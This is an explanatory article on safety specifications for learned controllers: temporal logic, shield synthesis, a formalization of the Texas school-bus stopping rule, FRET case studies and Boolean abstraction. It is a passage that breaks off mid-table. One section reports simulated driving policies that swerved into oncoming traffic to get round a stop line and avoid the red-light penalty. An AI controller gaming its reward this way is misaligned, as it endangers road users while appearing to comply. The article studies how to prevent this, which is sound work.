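# Safety specifications for learned controllers: stating rules about data and time for synthesis tools

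## Safety rules, learned controllers and synthesis tools

A safety specification is a formula that separates what a system may do from what it must never do. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned from data or trial and error how to choose a system's actions. Researchers connect the two with synthesis tools, which take a specification and automatically build a program that obeys it. They hope, for example, that a neural network can steer a car while a small component built from a traffic rule makes sure the car stops for every school bus with its signals on. Somebody must first write the rule in a language that can express it and that the tool can process, but more expressive languages tend to be harder to process.

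Learned controllers already drive robotaxis on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories for the car. Waymo trains the model partly in simulation, by rewarding or penalizing its actions. A separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer also uses AI and holds the trajectories to physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo does not describe the layer as synthesized from formulas.

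### Why a penalty does not secure a rule

Many such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. At each step the controller observes its surroundings and picks an action, and the training program returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the controller to increase the expected sum of rewards. A designer who wants the controller to respect a rule can reduce the reward whenever the controller breaks it, but the controller may still get a higher total by breaking the rule occasionally. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a controller that has stopped exploring, and only does what it has learned to be best, is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

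Yun, Li and Azizan found in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that how often a controller obeys a safety rule can depend heavily on the size of the penalty for breaking it. In their simulation, a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling, so following the loop closely meant breaking the rule. They trained each kind of controller ten times and tested each result on 1,000 flights. The share of flights that stayed under the ceiling was 47.3% with a low penalty, 99.9% with a high penalty, and 100% with an added layer that moved every command into a safe range. In a lane-keeping task, the high-penalty controllers also reached 100% safety, but their sideways tracking error was about twice that of the controllers with the layer (1.11 metres against 0.53).

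So a heavy penalty can work well, but the designer has no way of knowing this before testing, or for situations that the tests left out. According to *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), a learned policy is most likely to lack any assurance in situations unlike those in training. The added layer's guarantee holds only if the equations for the drone's motion are right.

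A penalty can also fail to capture the rule it stands for. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing a stop line while its light was red. They then inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies in CARLA, a driving simulator. In about 16% of them, the car had swung into the oncoming lane, gone round the end of the stop line and entered the junction without incurring the penalty. The other 84% or so were violations only under CARLA's definition, which also covers a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. The detour is a problem for formulas as well as rewards, because a tool that perfectly enforced "never cross a red stop line" would also have allowed it.

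### Runs, and two kinds of property

A run is the sequence of what a system observed and did over time, such as red light and brake, red light and brake, green light and accelerate. A specification sorts runs into allowed and forbidden ones. It is a safety property if every violation shows after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can repair it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below 1 litre. If it does, refilling the tank afterwards does not undo the violation.

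A liveness property is one that no finite part of a run can show to be violated. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example "The drone eventually reaches its destination", which may still come true however long the drone has circled. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. "The drone reaches its destination within 30 minutes" is violated if the drone has not arrived when the 30 minutes are up. The difference matters when enforcing a rule on a running system. A safety property always has a last moment at which intervening still helps. With a liveness property, as Koenighofer and colleagues observe, any intervention may be premature, since the controller might have met the requirement on its own later.

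### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is the usual language for such properties. Its basic statements, or atoms, are true or false at each step of a run. The connectives *not*, *and*, *or* and *if–then* combine them, and a few operators refer to later steps. One example is a car at a traffic light, with two atoms, "stopped" and "green", and three possible runs. LTL deals with endless runs, so the last column repeats forever.

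| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red, stopped | red, stopped | red, stopped | green, stopped | green, moving |
| B | red, stopped | red, stopped | red, stopped | red, stopped | red, stopped |
| C | red, stopped | red, stopped | red, moving | red, moving | green, moving |

A formula is true of a run if it holds at step 1.

- *Next*, written X, looks one step ahead. "X stopped" is true of all three runs, since the car stands still at step 2. "XX stopped" looks at step 3 and is false of run C.
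- *Always*, written G, covers the present step and every later one. "G stopped" is true of run B only.
- *Eventually*, written F, requires at least one such step. "F green" is true of A and C and false of B.
- *Until*, written U, joins two statements. "stopped U green" requires that the light is green at some step and that the car is stopped at every step before it. Run A qualifies. Run C fails because the car moves at step 3, and run B fails because green never comes.
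- *Weak until*, written W, drops the demand that the second statement ever comes true. If it never does, the first must hold forever. "stopped W green" is true of A and B and false of C.

Run B is the reason for having two kinds of until. The driver in that run did nothing wrong, because the light was stuck. The run still violates the formula with U, which requires the light to change, something no driver can control. With W, the formula is a safety property about the car. Run C violates it at step 3, and run B never does.

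Operators can be nested. In the water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, each step lasts one second, and the inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The half of this rule that covers closing is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). If the valve is open at any step and closed at the next, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The run open, close, close, close, open satisfies this formula, while open, close, open violates it at the third step.

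### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis is the task of building a program whose runs all satisfy a formula, whatever the environment does. This is harder than checking a finished run against the formula, which is easy. Computer scientists treat synthesis as a game between two players, the environment and the system. They divide the atoms into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. In each turn the environment moves first and the system responds. For example, the light turns red and the car brakes. An endless sequence of turns is a play. The system wins a play if the resulting run satisfies the formula, and its strategy is winning only if it wins every play. The environment includes weather, other drivers and faulty lights. Treating these as an opponent ensures that a winning strategy also handles unfavorable inputs that arise by chance.

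A specification is realizable if a winning strategy exists, meaning a controller that satisfies it against every behaviour of the environment. Satisfiability is a much weaker condition, since it requires only one run that makes the formula true. For example, the rule G(brake ↔ X red) requires the car to brake at a step exactly when the light will be red at the next step. The rule is satisfiable because it holds in a run where the light is always red and the car always brakes. But no controller can guarantee it, because the car must decide before the light's next colour is determined. If the rule instead requires the car to brake exactly when the light is red at the current step, it becomes realizable. Unrealizable specifications are common enough in practice to need their own methods.

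For safety properties, a tool can solve the game by working backwards from the unsafe states. It adds every state from which the environment can force the play into one of them, whatever the system does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, and an action is safe if it keeps the play there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, by Alechina and Logan, gives an example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "go". Only state 2 is unsafe, but in state 1 the environment can force a move to state 2 after either action, so state 1 is also excluded. Only state 0 remains, and the only safe action in it is "stay".

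Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, and the game can be very large. According to Alechina and Logan, the automaton that a tool derives from a safety formula of length n can be doubly exponential in n, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

### Shields

A shield applies this machinery to an existing controller. It checks each action against a specification and replaces any that would lead to a violation, so nobody has to synthesize the whole controller. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* with a robot that must never turn left twice in a row, written G(left → X ¬left), where ¬ means "not". Suppose the robot can only turn left or right, and its controller proposes left, left, left, right. The shield passes the first action and replaces the second with right. It passes the third because the robot last turned right,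 and it also passes the fourth, so the robot turns left, right, left, right. The shield only has to remember whether the last executed action was a left turn.

That shield is called a post-shield because it corrects actions after the controller proposes them. A pre-shield restricts the available actions beforehand. After a left turn it offers the controller only "right", and at other times it offers both. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a restricted list of actions. A post-shield works with any controller, including one that is already trained. During training, however, it can obscure which action earned the reward, because the robot proposes one action and receives the reward for another. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield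 chose.

The idea came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) considered circuits too complex to verify in full, such as a traffic-light controller for a crossing of a highway and a farm road. They selected a few critical properties, including that the two roads never have green at the same time and that both lights are red between one road's green and the other's. Their shield had to enforce these properties while changing the circuit's output as little as possible. It needed no model of the traffic, because the properties concerned only the circuit's inputs and outputs.

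Alshiekh and colleagues extended shields to reinforcement learning, which required a model of the environment. In their water tank example, the level depends on the valve, the outflow and time, so the controller cannot set it directly. The tank holds 100 litres, the open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. To derive this limit, the tool needs an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified, finite description written by hand that covers everything the real tank might do. If the real tank does something outside the description, the guarantee no longer holds. In the underlying game, such a case counts as a win for the system, a choice that Alechina and Logan call debatable.

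Within their models, the shields worked as expected from the theory. In a small simulated world where a car learned to drive round a block, the unshielded learner was still crashing into walls at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed. The tool built that shield in two seconds. The difficulty of making the model limits the method's use. Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding is little used in reinforcement learning, partly because few practitioners have the expertise to write such models, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the necessary knowledge of the environment as seldom available in practice. Some newer methods try to learn what they need instead. *RECREG* (2026), for example, trains a backup policy to take over from the main one, but aims to ensure safety only with high probability.

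### True-or-false statements and real rules

Alshiekh and colleagues divided the tank's level into three labels (below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, above 99) before synthesis. The specification contains the conditions "level > 0" and "level < 100", but the automaton for the rule read only the labels, so the synthesis tool did no arithmetic. Similarly, the shield for their simulated car received labels showing which side of the car was less than 60 pixels from a wall, but not the distance. Somebody had to choose the 60-pixel threshold outside the formula, so the synthesis tool cannot check that choice, and a rule with a different distance needs new labels.

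Elapsed time raises the same difficulty. The tank rule needed a chain of "next" operators to express three seconds, one for each second. For the same rule, a controller that acts ten times a second would need a chain ten times as long. The computation that synthesis requires can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

In 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues described shielding as still limited to specifications with true-or-false inputs and outputs, which ruled out many systems that depend on richer data. Kim, Corsi and colleagues likewise argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that specifications for real robots have to cover continuous states and actions. Traffic rules contain many such quantities, including distance from a bus, speed and duration. To state these rules directly, a logic needs atoms that are statements about numbers.

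## Writing one driving rule as a formula

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its signals on. Robotaxis have broken this rule on real roads. The rule is a useful example because it combines distance, speed, an order of events and a list of exceptions. Section 545.066 of the Texas *Transportation Code* sets out two duties. A driver approaching the bus from either direction "shall stop before reaching the school bus". The driver then "may not proceed until" the bus resumes motion, the bus driver signals the car to go, or the visual signal goes off. The code applies such duties to the vehicle as well as to its operator.

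### From statute to formula

1. Separate what the environment controls from what the car controls. The environment determines whether the bus is standing still, whether its signal is on and whether its driver waves the car on. The car chooses only its acceleration. Its speed v and its distance d from the bus follow from that choice and the laws of motion, so they fit neither group neatly. NASA engineers had the same difficulty with a concept aircraft in Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*. They declared airspeed an output and added a rule that it changes by at most 10 knots per step. Without such a limit, a tool could satisfy other rules by letting the airspeed jump. For the car, one can treat d and v as measured inputs and add the laws of motion as assumptions.

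2. Choose the atoms. Three are plain true-or-false statements: *busStopped*, *signal* and *wave*. The others compare numbers, such as v = 0 and d ≥ 0. Here d is the distance in metres from the front of the car to a stopping point just short of the bus, so d becomes negative once the car has passed that point. Some shorthand keeps the formulas readable. *Released* means ¬busStopped ∨ wave ∨ ¬signal, where ∨ is "or". *Halted* means v = 0 ∧ d ≥ 0. *Duty*, the condition that triggers the rule, is busStopped ∧ signal ∧ d ≥ 0 for now.

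3. Write the two duties, using weak until:

   Stop: G(duty → (d ≥ 0 W (halted ∨ released)))

   Remain: G((duty ∧ halted) → (v = 0 W released))

Under the first formula, the car may not pass the stopping point before it has halted or a release has come. Under the second, a car that has halted stands still until a release comes. Strong until would also require that a release comes, so a driver waiting correctly behind a broken-down bus with its lights flashing would violate the rule, as with the stuck traffic light. Weak until avoids this, but the car must then wait as long as the lights flash. Alves and Schwammberger (2022) note in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* that an automated car needs another rule or plan for defective traffic lights, or it could stand there forever. The bus driver can at least wave the car on.

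4. Add the exceptions. On a highway with separate roadways, a driver need not stop for a bus on a different roadway. If the highway also has controlled access, the driver need not stop for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross. Two more atoms cover these cases, and *duty* becomes busStopped ∧ signal ∧ sameRoadway ∧ ¬exemptZone ∧ d ≥ 0. The atom *sameRoadway* has a legal definition behind it. A barrier, a clearly marked dividing section or a space closed to vehicles separates two roadways, but a left-turn lane does not. On a road whose two directions have only a turning lane between them, oncoming cars must therefore stop too.

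5. Test the draft on a hard case. A car travelling at 35 mph (15.65 m/s) that brakes at b = 4 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 15.65²/8, or about 31 metres, to stop. If the signal comes on when the stopping point is 20 metres ahead, the car will pass that point at about 21 mph even if it brakes at once. The environment decides when the signal comes on, so the draft rule is unrealizable. The remedy is a guard, a condition that limits the duty to cases where the car can stop. In *duty*, d ≥ v²/(2b) replaces d ≥ 0.

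The guard is an engineer's addition, since section 545.066 makes no allowance for stopping distance. The Texas Legislature did tie section 545.062, the rule on following other vehicles, to the distance a driver needs to stop safely.

If the signal comes on 50 metres ahead of the car in the example, the guarded rule requires the car to stop from that step on, even if it fails to brake and gets too close to stop. But the car can avoid the requirement by speeding up beforehand. At 45 mph it needs about 51 metres to stop, so if it accelerated to that speed while the bus was slowing down, and the signal then came on 40 metres ahead, the formula would allow it to drive past. A separate speed-limit rule would narrow this loophole. The formula also places no requirement on a car that is already too close to stop when the signal comes on, not even to brake, so that case needs its own rule.

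The choice of b also affects how many cars the rule excuses. Braking at 6.1 m/s² would stop the car in the example within 20 metres, but a lower rate, chosen for comfort, would lengthen the stopping distance and excuse more cars. The expression v²/(2b) also leaves out reaction time, and a half-second delay would add about 8 metres at 35 mph.

The guard is also nonlinear, because it multiplies the variable v by itself, and many solvers handle sums of variables much better than products. One solution is to replace it with the linear condition d ≥ 2v, which guarantees that a car can stop when b = 4 and its speed is at most 16 m/s. At 35 mph this condition requires 31.3 metres instead of 30.6, but at 8 m/s it requires 16 metres when the car needs only 8, so the rule would exempt a car that could easily have stopped.

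### What the wording leaves open

The code defines the visual signal by reference to section 547.701, which requires every school bus to have four alternately flashing red lights and makes a movable stop arm optional (FindLaw, 2024). Official explanations of the rule differ. A notice from the Texas Department of Public Safety, *DPS Highlights School Bus Safety Efforts* (2017), describes the signal as flashing red lights or a stop sign. *School Buses and School Zones* (TMCEC, 2020), a handout from a training centre for municipal courts, tells drivers to stop for flashing red lights. The formula needs a single definition. The cautious reading is "lights or arm", which makes the car wait until both are off. Under "lights and arm", the car would never have to stop for a bus without an arm.

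Section 545.066 covers only stops to receive or discharge a student, but bus drivers may also use the lights while handing out food to students or their parents. The formula has no atom for the purpose of the stop, so the car stops in both cases.

The law sets no distance for "approaching". The first formula doesn't need one, because it restricts the car only at the stopping point, but the second does. Suppose a car is waiting at a red traffic light 300 metres from the bus. Because it has halted and the bus's signal is on, the second formula forbids it to move when the traffic light turns green. *Halted* therefore needs an upper limit D on the distance to the bus. The nearest figure in the law is in section 547.701, which requires the bus's signal lights to be visible at 500 feet (about 150 metres), but that is a requirement for lamps. Alves and Schwammberger needed a similar constant when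 they formalized British junction rules. They count a car as "at the road junction" once it is closer than some distance, which they leave open because it depends on the circumstances.

The formula must define "stopped" for both vehicles. A speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero, so a practical formula would replace v = 0 with a small threshold. At a threshold of 0.1 m/s, a car could roll 6 metres in a minute and still count as stopped. For the bus, the opposite error matters, where a stopped bus counts as moving. The law lets the car go when the bus resumes motion, so if the bus rocks as children climb in and a sensor reports one step of movement, *released* becomes true and the car may leave. A more careful definition would require the bus to have moved for some minimum time or distance.

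With these choices made, the rule looks like this:

| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| released | ¬busStopped ∨ wave ∨ ¬signal |
| halted | v = 0 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ D |
| duty | busStopped ∧ signal ∧ sameRoadway ∧ ¬exemptZone ∧ d ≥ v²/(2b) |
| Stop | G(duty → (d ≥ 0 W (halted ∨ released))) |
| Remain | G((duty ∧ halted) → (v = 0 W released)) |

### Specification patterns

Few engineers would write the last two lines unaided. In the late 1990s Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of specification patterns, which are ready-made formulas for recurring requirements. They collected more than 500 specifications and found that most were instances of their patterns. A pattern specifies what must or must not happen. For example, *absence* means that something never happens, *response* that one event always leads to another, and *precedence* that one event must come before another.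 A scope specifies the part of the run to which the pattern applies.

The catalogue has patterns for both halves of the bus rule. "S precedes P, after Q until R" has the formula G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W (S ∨ R))). Replacing S with halting, P with passing the stopping point, Q with *duty* and R with *released* gives the Stop formula, apart from a redundant ¬released. The Remain formula is the *universality* pattern (something holds throughout) with the same scope.

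The choice of scope still needs care, because the catalogue also offers a similar-sounding scope, "between Q and R", that applies only if R eventually occurs. With that scope, a car could drive past a bus whose lights never went off, because the rule would not apply to a stretch of the run that has no end.

### Structured English: the bus rule in FRET

Another aid is a restricted form of English that a program can translate into logic. NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, accepts requirements in such a language, called FRETish. Each requirement fills a fixed series of fields. The component and the response are mandatory, along with the word "shall". The bus rule becomes two requirements, in which *passed* stands for d < 0:

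| Field | Stop | Remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: when the requirement is in force | while same_roadway and not exempt_zone | while same_roadway and not exempt_zone |
| Condition: what triggers it | upon bus_stopped and signal and d ≥ v²/(2b) | upon bus_stopped and signal and halted |
| Component: what it applies to | the car | the car |
| Timing: when the response is due | before passed | until released |
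| Response: what must hold | halted or released | v = 0 |

The second requirement, read field by field, is close to ordinary English: upon halting at a stopped bus with its signal on, the car shall until released satisfy v = 0. FRETish allows standard arithmetic symbols, so an engineer can write the guard in it. Checking the guard is harder because the tool's analysis, as Pressburger and colleagues describe it, deals with linear arithmetic.

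Pressburger and colleagues used a model checker to show that one of their "until" requirements was equivalent to an "always" rule under which the awaited event need never occur. FRET's "until" must therefore be weak, which is the right meaning here.

The LTL formulas above apply at every step, whereas a FRETish condition, according to Pressburger and colleagues, triggers the requirement only when it changes from false to true, or if it is already true when the scope begins. Suppose the bus driver waves briefly at a car waiting 10 metres back. Once the driver's hand is down, the bus is still standing with its signal on, so the LTL version requires the car to stop again. The FRETish version allows the car to go because the condition has not changed from false to true again.

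In other cases, the same convention gives the wrong result. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, needed four versions of one autopilot requirement. In English, if the aircraft was rolled by more than 30 degrees when "roll hold" mode engaged, the autopilot had to set its target roll angle to 30 degrees in the direction of the actual roll. FRET's simulator showed that the first version applied only at the step where the condition became true, while the team wanted it to apply whenever the condition held. The second version fixed this but hid the moment of engagement inside a variable. The third made the mode explicit, and a model checker found that the autopilot model violated it. The fourth matched the model and passed, but it set the target to the roll angle from the previous step and didn't mention 30 degrees. It therefore described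 the model's behavior instead of the English requirement. The team suspected that the model was incomplete or wrong.

### What the case studies found

Mavridou and colleagues expressed 69 of 74 aerospace requirements in FRETish. FRET then had 112 templates, one for each combination of field types, but they used only seven. One template, "the component shall always satisfy", covered 75% of the formalized requirements. Expressing a requirement did not guarantee that a tool could check it. Their model checker reached no verdict on 18 of the 64 requirements it analysed, including all seven for a guidance algorithm whose model contains square roots, vectors and matrices.

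Formalizing a requirement often shows that something is missing from it. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes an industrial partner's 14 English requirements for an aircraft engine controller, which became 42 after ten months of monthly meetings. The phrase "under sensor faults" turned out to mean that a sensor's value was missing or had strayed from its nominal value by a set percentage. The discussions also established when certain requirements should start and stop applying, which the English had omitted. Pressburger and colleagues found a similar omission in their own rules, which specified when an aircraft should change flight mode but not that it should otherwise stay in the same mode. Their analysis produced a run in which the aircraft jumped from flying on its wings directly to hovering mode. The second duty in the bus rule prevents the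 equivalent mistake.

Formalizing requirements can also reduce their number. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalized 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress and ended up with 117, largely because requirements from different hazards often came out the same. In the final set, 70.1% used the timing "immediately" or "before". The rule "stop before reaching the bus" also needs "before". The team replaced vague words with numbers on the advice of an expert who had run dressing experiments. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and 5 steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9.

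The translation into FRETish lost some meaning. One English requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which covers only how the robot responds after it detects speech.

Other requirements did not fit the language. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, an overview of four case studies, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) report formalizing 121 of 142 requirements for a lung ventilator. The language also lacked quantifiers, the logical terms for "for every" and "there is", so they had to rely on a naming convention to write rules about all of an engine's sensors. The bus rule has the same limitation, because d is the distance to one particular bus. A road with two buses needs either a second copy of the formula or a logic that can express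 "for every school bus".

In all these studies, teams report on their own use of FRET, without a comparison group that wrote formulas directly. The studies show that engineers can state many real requirements in FRET and that doing so exposes gaps, but they don't separate the tool's benefit from that of the long discussions with experts. The dressing study needed about ten hours of clarifications from an expert over ten weeks. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) calls encoding an entire traffic code arduous and notes that researchers often start with a subset, such as highway rules. To reduce the work, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have language models draft the structured English.

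## Rules about numbers: temporal logic over theories

LTL modulo theories is linear temporal logic with atoms that can be statements about data, such as d ≥ 2v. A run gives every variable a value at every step. These values determine whether each atom is true at each step, and the connectives and temporal operators then work as they do in ordinary LTL. For example, a run that starts with x = 4 and y = 5, followed by x = 9 and y = 7, violates the formula G(y > x) because y > x is true at step 1 but false at step 2.

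The atoms come from a theory, which consists of a domain of values and the constants, operations and comparisons that apply to them. These are common choices:

| Theory | What atoms may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear integer arithmetic | whole numbers, addition, comparison, multiplication by constants | 2x + y ≤ 10 |
| Linear real arithmetic | the same for real numbers | d ≥ 2v |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | also products of variables | d ≥ v²/(2b) |
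| Arrays | entries of a list, selected by position | reading[i] ≤ 50 |

The nonlinear example is the guard in the school bus rule, and d ≥ 2v is its linear replacement.

All the values in an atom must come from the same step, because rules that compare values from different steps quickly become undecidable. With this restriction, the logic adds data to LTL but no new patterns over time. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) proves this for finite runs by showing that such formulas can define exactly the same sequences of true and false as plain LTL.

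### Why hand-made labels fall short

The older way to handle numbers is to cut them into cells by hand, as in the water tank example. This works if every atom compares one variable with a fixed number, but not if atoms compare variables with each other. Suppose a rule requires y ≤ x, and an engineer has cut both variables into cells five units wide. If x and y both lie between 10 and 14, the labels do not show whether the rule holds. For x = 12, the value y = 11 satisfies it and y = 13 does not. If the engineer counts the whole cell as a violation, the shield blocks safe actions. If the engineer accepts the cell, the shield no longer guarantees the rule. Narrower cells reduce the error but require more labels. If the variables are real numbers or unbounded integers, no finite set of cells removes the error completely.

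Another shortcut is to give each atom its own true-or-false variable and ignore the numbers behind it. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how this fails for a car engine controller that regulates the mixture of air and fuel, where μ is the mixture's relative error. In power mode, |μ| must stay below 0.2. After a switch from power mode to normal mode, |μ| must stay below 0.02 until power mode returns. A shield that treats "|μ| < 0.2" and "|μ| < 0.02" as unrelated variables can output a combination that no value of μ satisfies. If |μ| is 0.3 just after the switch to normal mode, both atoms are false, and the rule requires only "|μ| < 0.02" to become true. The shield changes as little as it can, so it makes that atom true and leaves the other false, which would require |μ| to be both below 0.02 and at least 0.2.

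Wu and colleagues look for impossible combinations of true and false atoms during synthesis and exclude them from the game. One could instead forbid such a combination when it comes up and ask the shield for another, but the shield has to correct an output within the same step, and nobody can say in advance how many attempts it would need. When the shield has to intervene, a solver turns the chosen combination into an actual number.

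### Boolean abstraction, worked through

*Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2023) presents a general way to remove numbers from a specification without changing whether it is realizable. The method, Boolean abstraction, replaces each atom with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations of truth values the system can bring about. Any existing LTL synthesis tool can process the result.

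A small rule about two integers shows how it works. At each step the environment picks x, and the system answers with y.

G((x ≤ 9 → X y ≥ 10) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x))

After a low x, the next y must be at least 10. When x is high, the current y must not exceed it. The rule has three atoms, since x ≥ 10 is simply the negation of x ≤ 9. Call them *low* (x ≤ 9), *big* (y ≥ 10) and *within* (y ≤ x). Replacing the atoms with these names gives a formula in plain LTL:

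G((low → X big) ∧ (¬low → within))

On its own, this formula makes the game too easy for the system. The method lets the system control all three variables, even though *low* depends only on the environment's number, and the formula no longer connects the variables to each other. For example, suppose the original rule required y < x instead of y ≤ x, and let *within* stand for y < x. The system could satisfy the LTL formula by setting *big* and *within* to true at every step. With actual integers, it would lose if the environment played 9 and then 10, because the system's second answer would have to be both at least 10 and less than 10.

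The stricter rule also shows that the choice of theory matters. For integers, y ≥ 10 means the same as y > 9, but if the rule uses y > 9 and the variables are real numbers, the system can win by always playing 9.5. Rodríguez and Sánchez give the same example with smaller numbers, where 1.5 is the winning answer.

The missing information is what the system can achieve for each x. In the original rule, with y ≤ x, its choice of y decides the truth of *big* and *within*, so there are four combinations to check:

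- y ≥ 10 and y ≤ x: this needs an integer from 10 up to x, so it is possible only if x ≥ 10.
- y ≥ 10 and y > x: this is always possible, because the system can choose a large enough y.
- y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x: this is always possible, because the system can choose a small enough y.
- y ≤ 9 and y > x: this needs an integer above x that is no greater than 9, so it is possible only if x ≤ 8.

The infinitely many values of x therefore fall into three classes:

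| Environment's move | y ≥ 10, y ≤ x | y ≥ 10, y > x | y ≤ 9, y ≤ x | y ≤ 9, y > x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 10 | possible | possible | possible | impossible |
| x = 9 | impossible | possible | possible | impossible |
| x ≤ 8 | impossible | possible | possible | possible |

The number 9 forms its own class because it counts as low but no integer lies between it and 10. An engineer dividing the data by hand would probably have made only two classes, low and high, and overlooked the separate class for 9.

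The added formula encodes this table. It gives the environment one new variable for each class, and exactly one of the three must be true at every step:

- *x ≥ 10* → ¬low ∧ (big ∨ within)
- *x = 9* → low ∧ (big ↔ ¬within)
- *x ≤ 8* → low ∧ ¬(big ∧ within)

The game no longer contains any numbers. The environment picks a class, and the system picks a combination from that row. Every x belongs to exactly one class, and every combination marked "possible" corresponds to some actual y. Each move in either game therefore has a counterpart in the other, so the two specifications are either both realizable or both unrealizable. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) builds on the same translation to explain why some rules have no solution.

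The controller can satisfy this rule by playing y = 10 at every step. *Big* is then always true, which meets the requirement that follows a low x. When x is 10 or more, *within* is also true, because 10 ≤ x.

### Which theories qualify, and the cost

A tool cannot rely on the reasoning that produced the table above, so it tests candidate rows, each of which is a set of combinations. For each candidate, the tool asks a solver whether there is an x for which some y produces each combination in the set and no y produces any combination outside it. Such questions have the form "there exists an x such that for all y". Boolean abstraction works for a theory if some procedure can always answer questions of this form. Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that realizability is then decidable for every LTL formula with atoms from that theory.

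Linear integer arithmetic meets the condition. Nonlinear real arithmetic also meets it, thanks to a method by the logician Alfred Tarski, so the bus rule can keep its squared speed. Integer arithmetic with multiplication of variables does not meet it. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

Even when a problem is decidable, solving it can be slow. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a row can be any set of these, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ candidate rows. Three atoms give 256 candidates, four give 65,536, and five give more than four billion. When Rodríguez and Sánchez tested every candidate, groups of three atoms took between three and four seconds, and groups of four that shared two variables took between 47 and 65 minutes. Tests on larger groups mostly did not finish.

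The faster algorithm uses each of the solver's answers to rule out other candidate rows. If the solver rejects a row, the algorithm looks for a small part of it that is already impossible and discards every candidate that contains that part. If the solver accepts a row, the algorithm skips any row that offers the system the same combinations and more, because the environment would gain nothing by using it. In the example, it can skip x ≤ 8, since x = 9 triggers the same duty and leaves the system fewer options. Atoms that share no variables can go into separate groups, which reduces the number of candidates. With these improvements, the largest group tested, with 12 atoms and four variables, took 6,571 seconds, or almost two hours. The LTL tool Strix then needed less than seven seconds to decide whether each translated specification was realizable.

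By this measure the bus rule is small. It has four numerical atoms, v = 0, d ≥ 0, d ≤ D and d ≥ v²/(2b), and so 16 combinations, of which only eight can occur if speed is never negative. For example, a stationary car satisfies the guard exactly when it has not passed the stopping point. The translation also shows why the rule needs the laws of motion as assumptions. Both d and v are inputs, and the car's acceleration appears in none of the atoms, so the car has only one combination available in each of the eight classes. Without those laws, the environment can move the car past the bus, which makes the rule unrealizable. But the laws relate the distance and speed at one step to those at the step before, and the atoms of this logic cannot express that relation.

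### A shield at work

Rodríguez and colleagues used Boolean abstraction to build two kinds of shield. One follows a single winning strategy for the translated game, using a Boolean controller that a synthesis tool has built in advance. At each step, the shield finds the class of the input, and the Boolean controller outputs one combination of truth values for that class. If the learned controller's proposed output produces that combination, the shield lets it through. Otherwise, the shield uses a solver to find a number that does.

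The other kind uses the winning region, which contains every winning move. This kind works out which combination the proposed output produces and intervenes only if no winning strategy could have chosen that combination in the current situation.

Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a run in which the environment plays 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the learned controller proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. Suppose the single strategy always makes *big* true, as the strategy of playing 10 does, and both shields choose the closest suitable number when they intervene.

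| Step | x | Values of y that the rule allows | Proposed y | Output with all winning moves | Output with one strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 or less | 6 | 6 | 10 |
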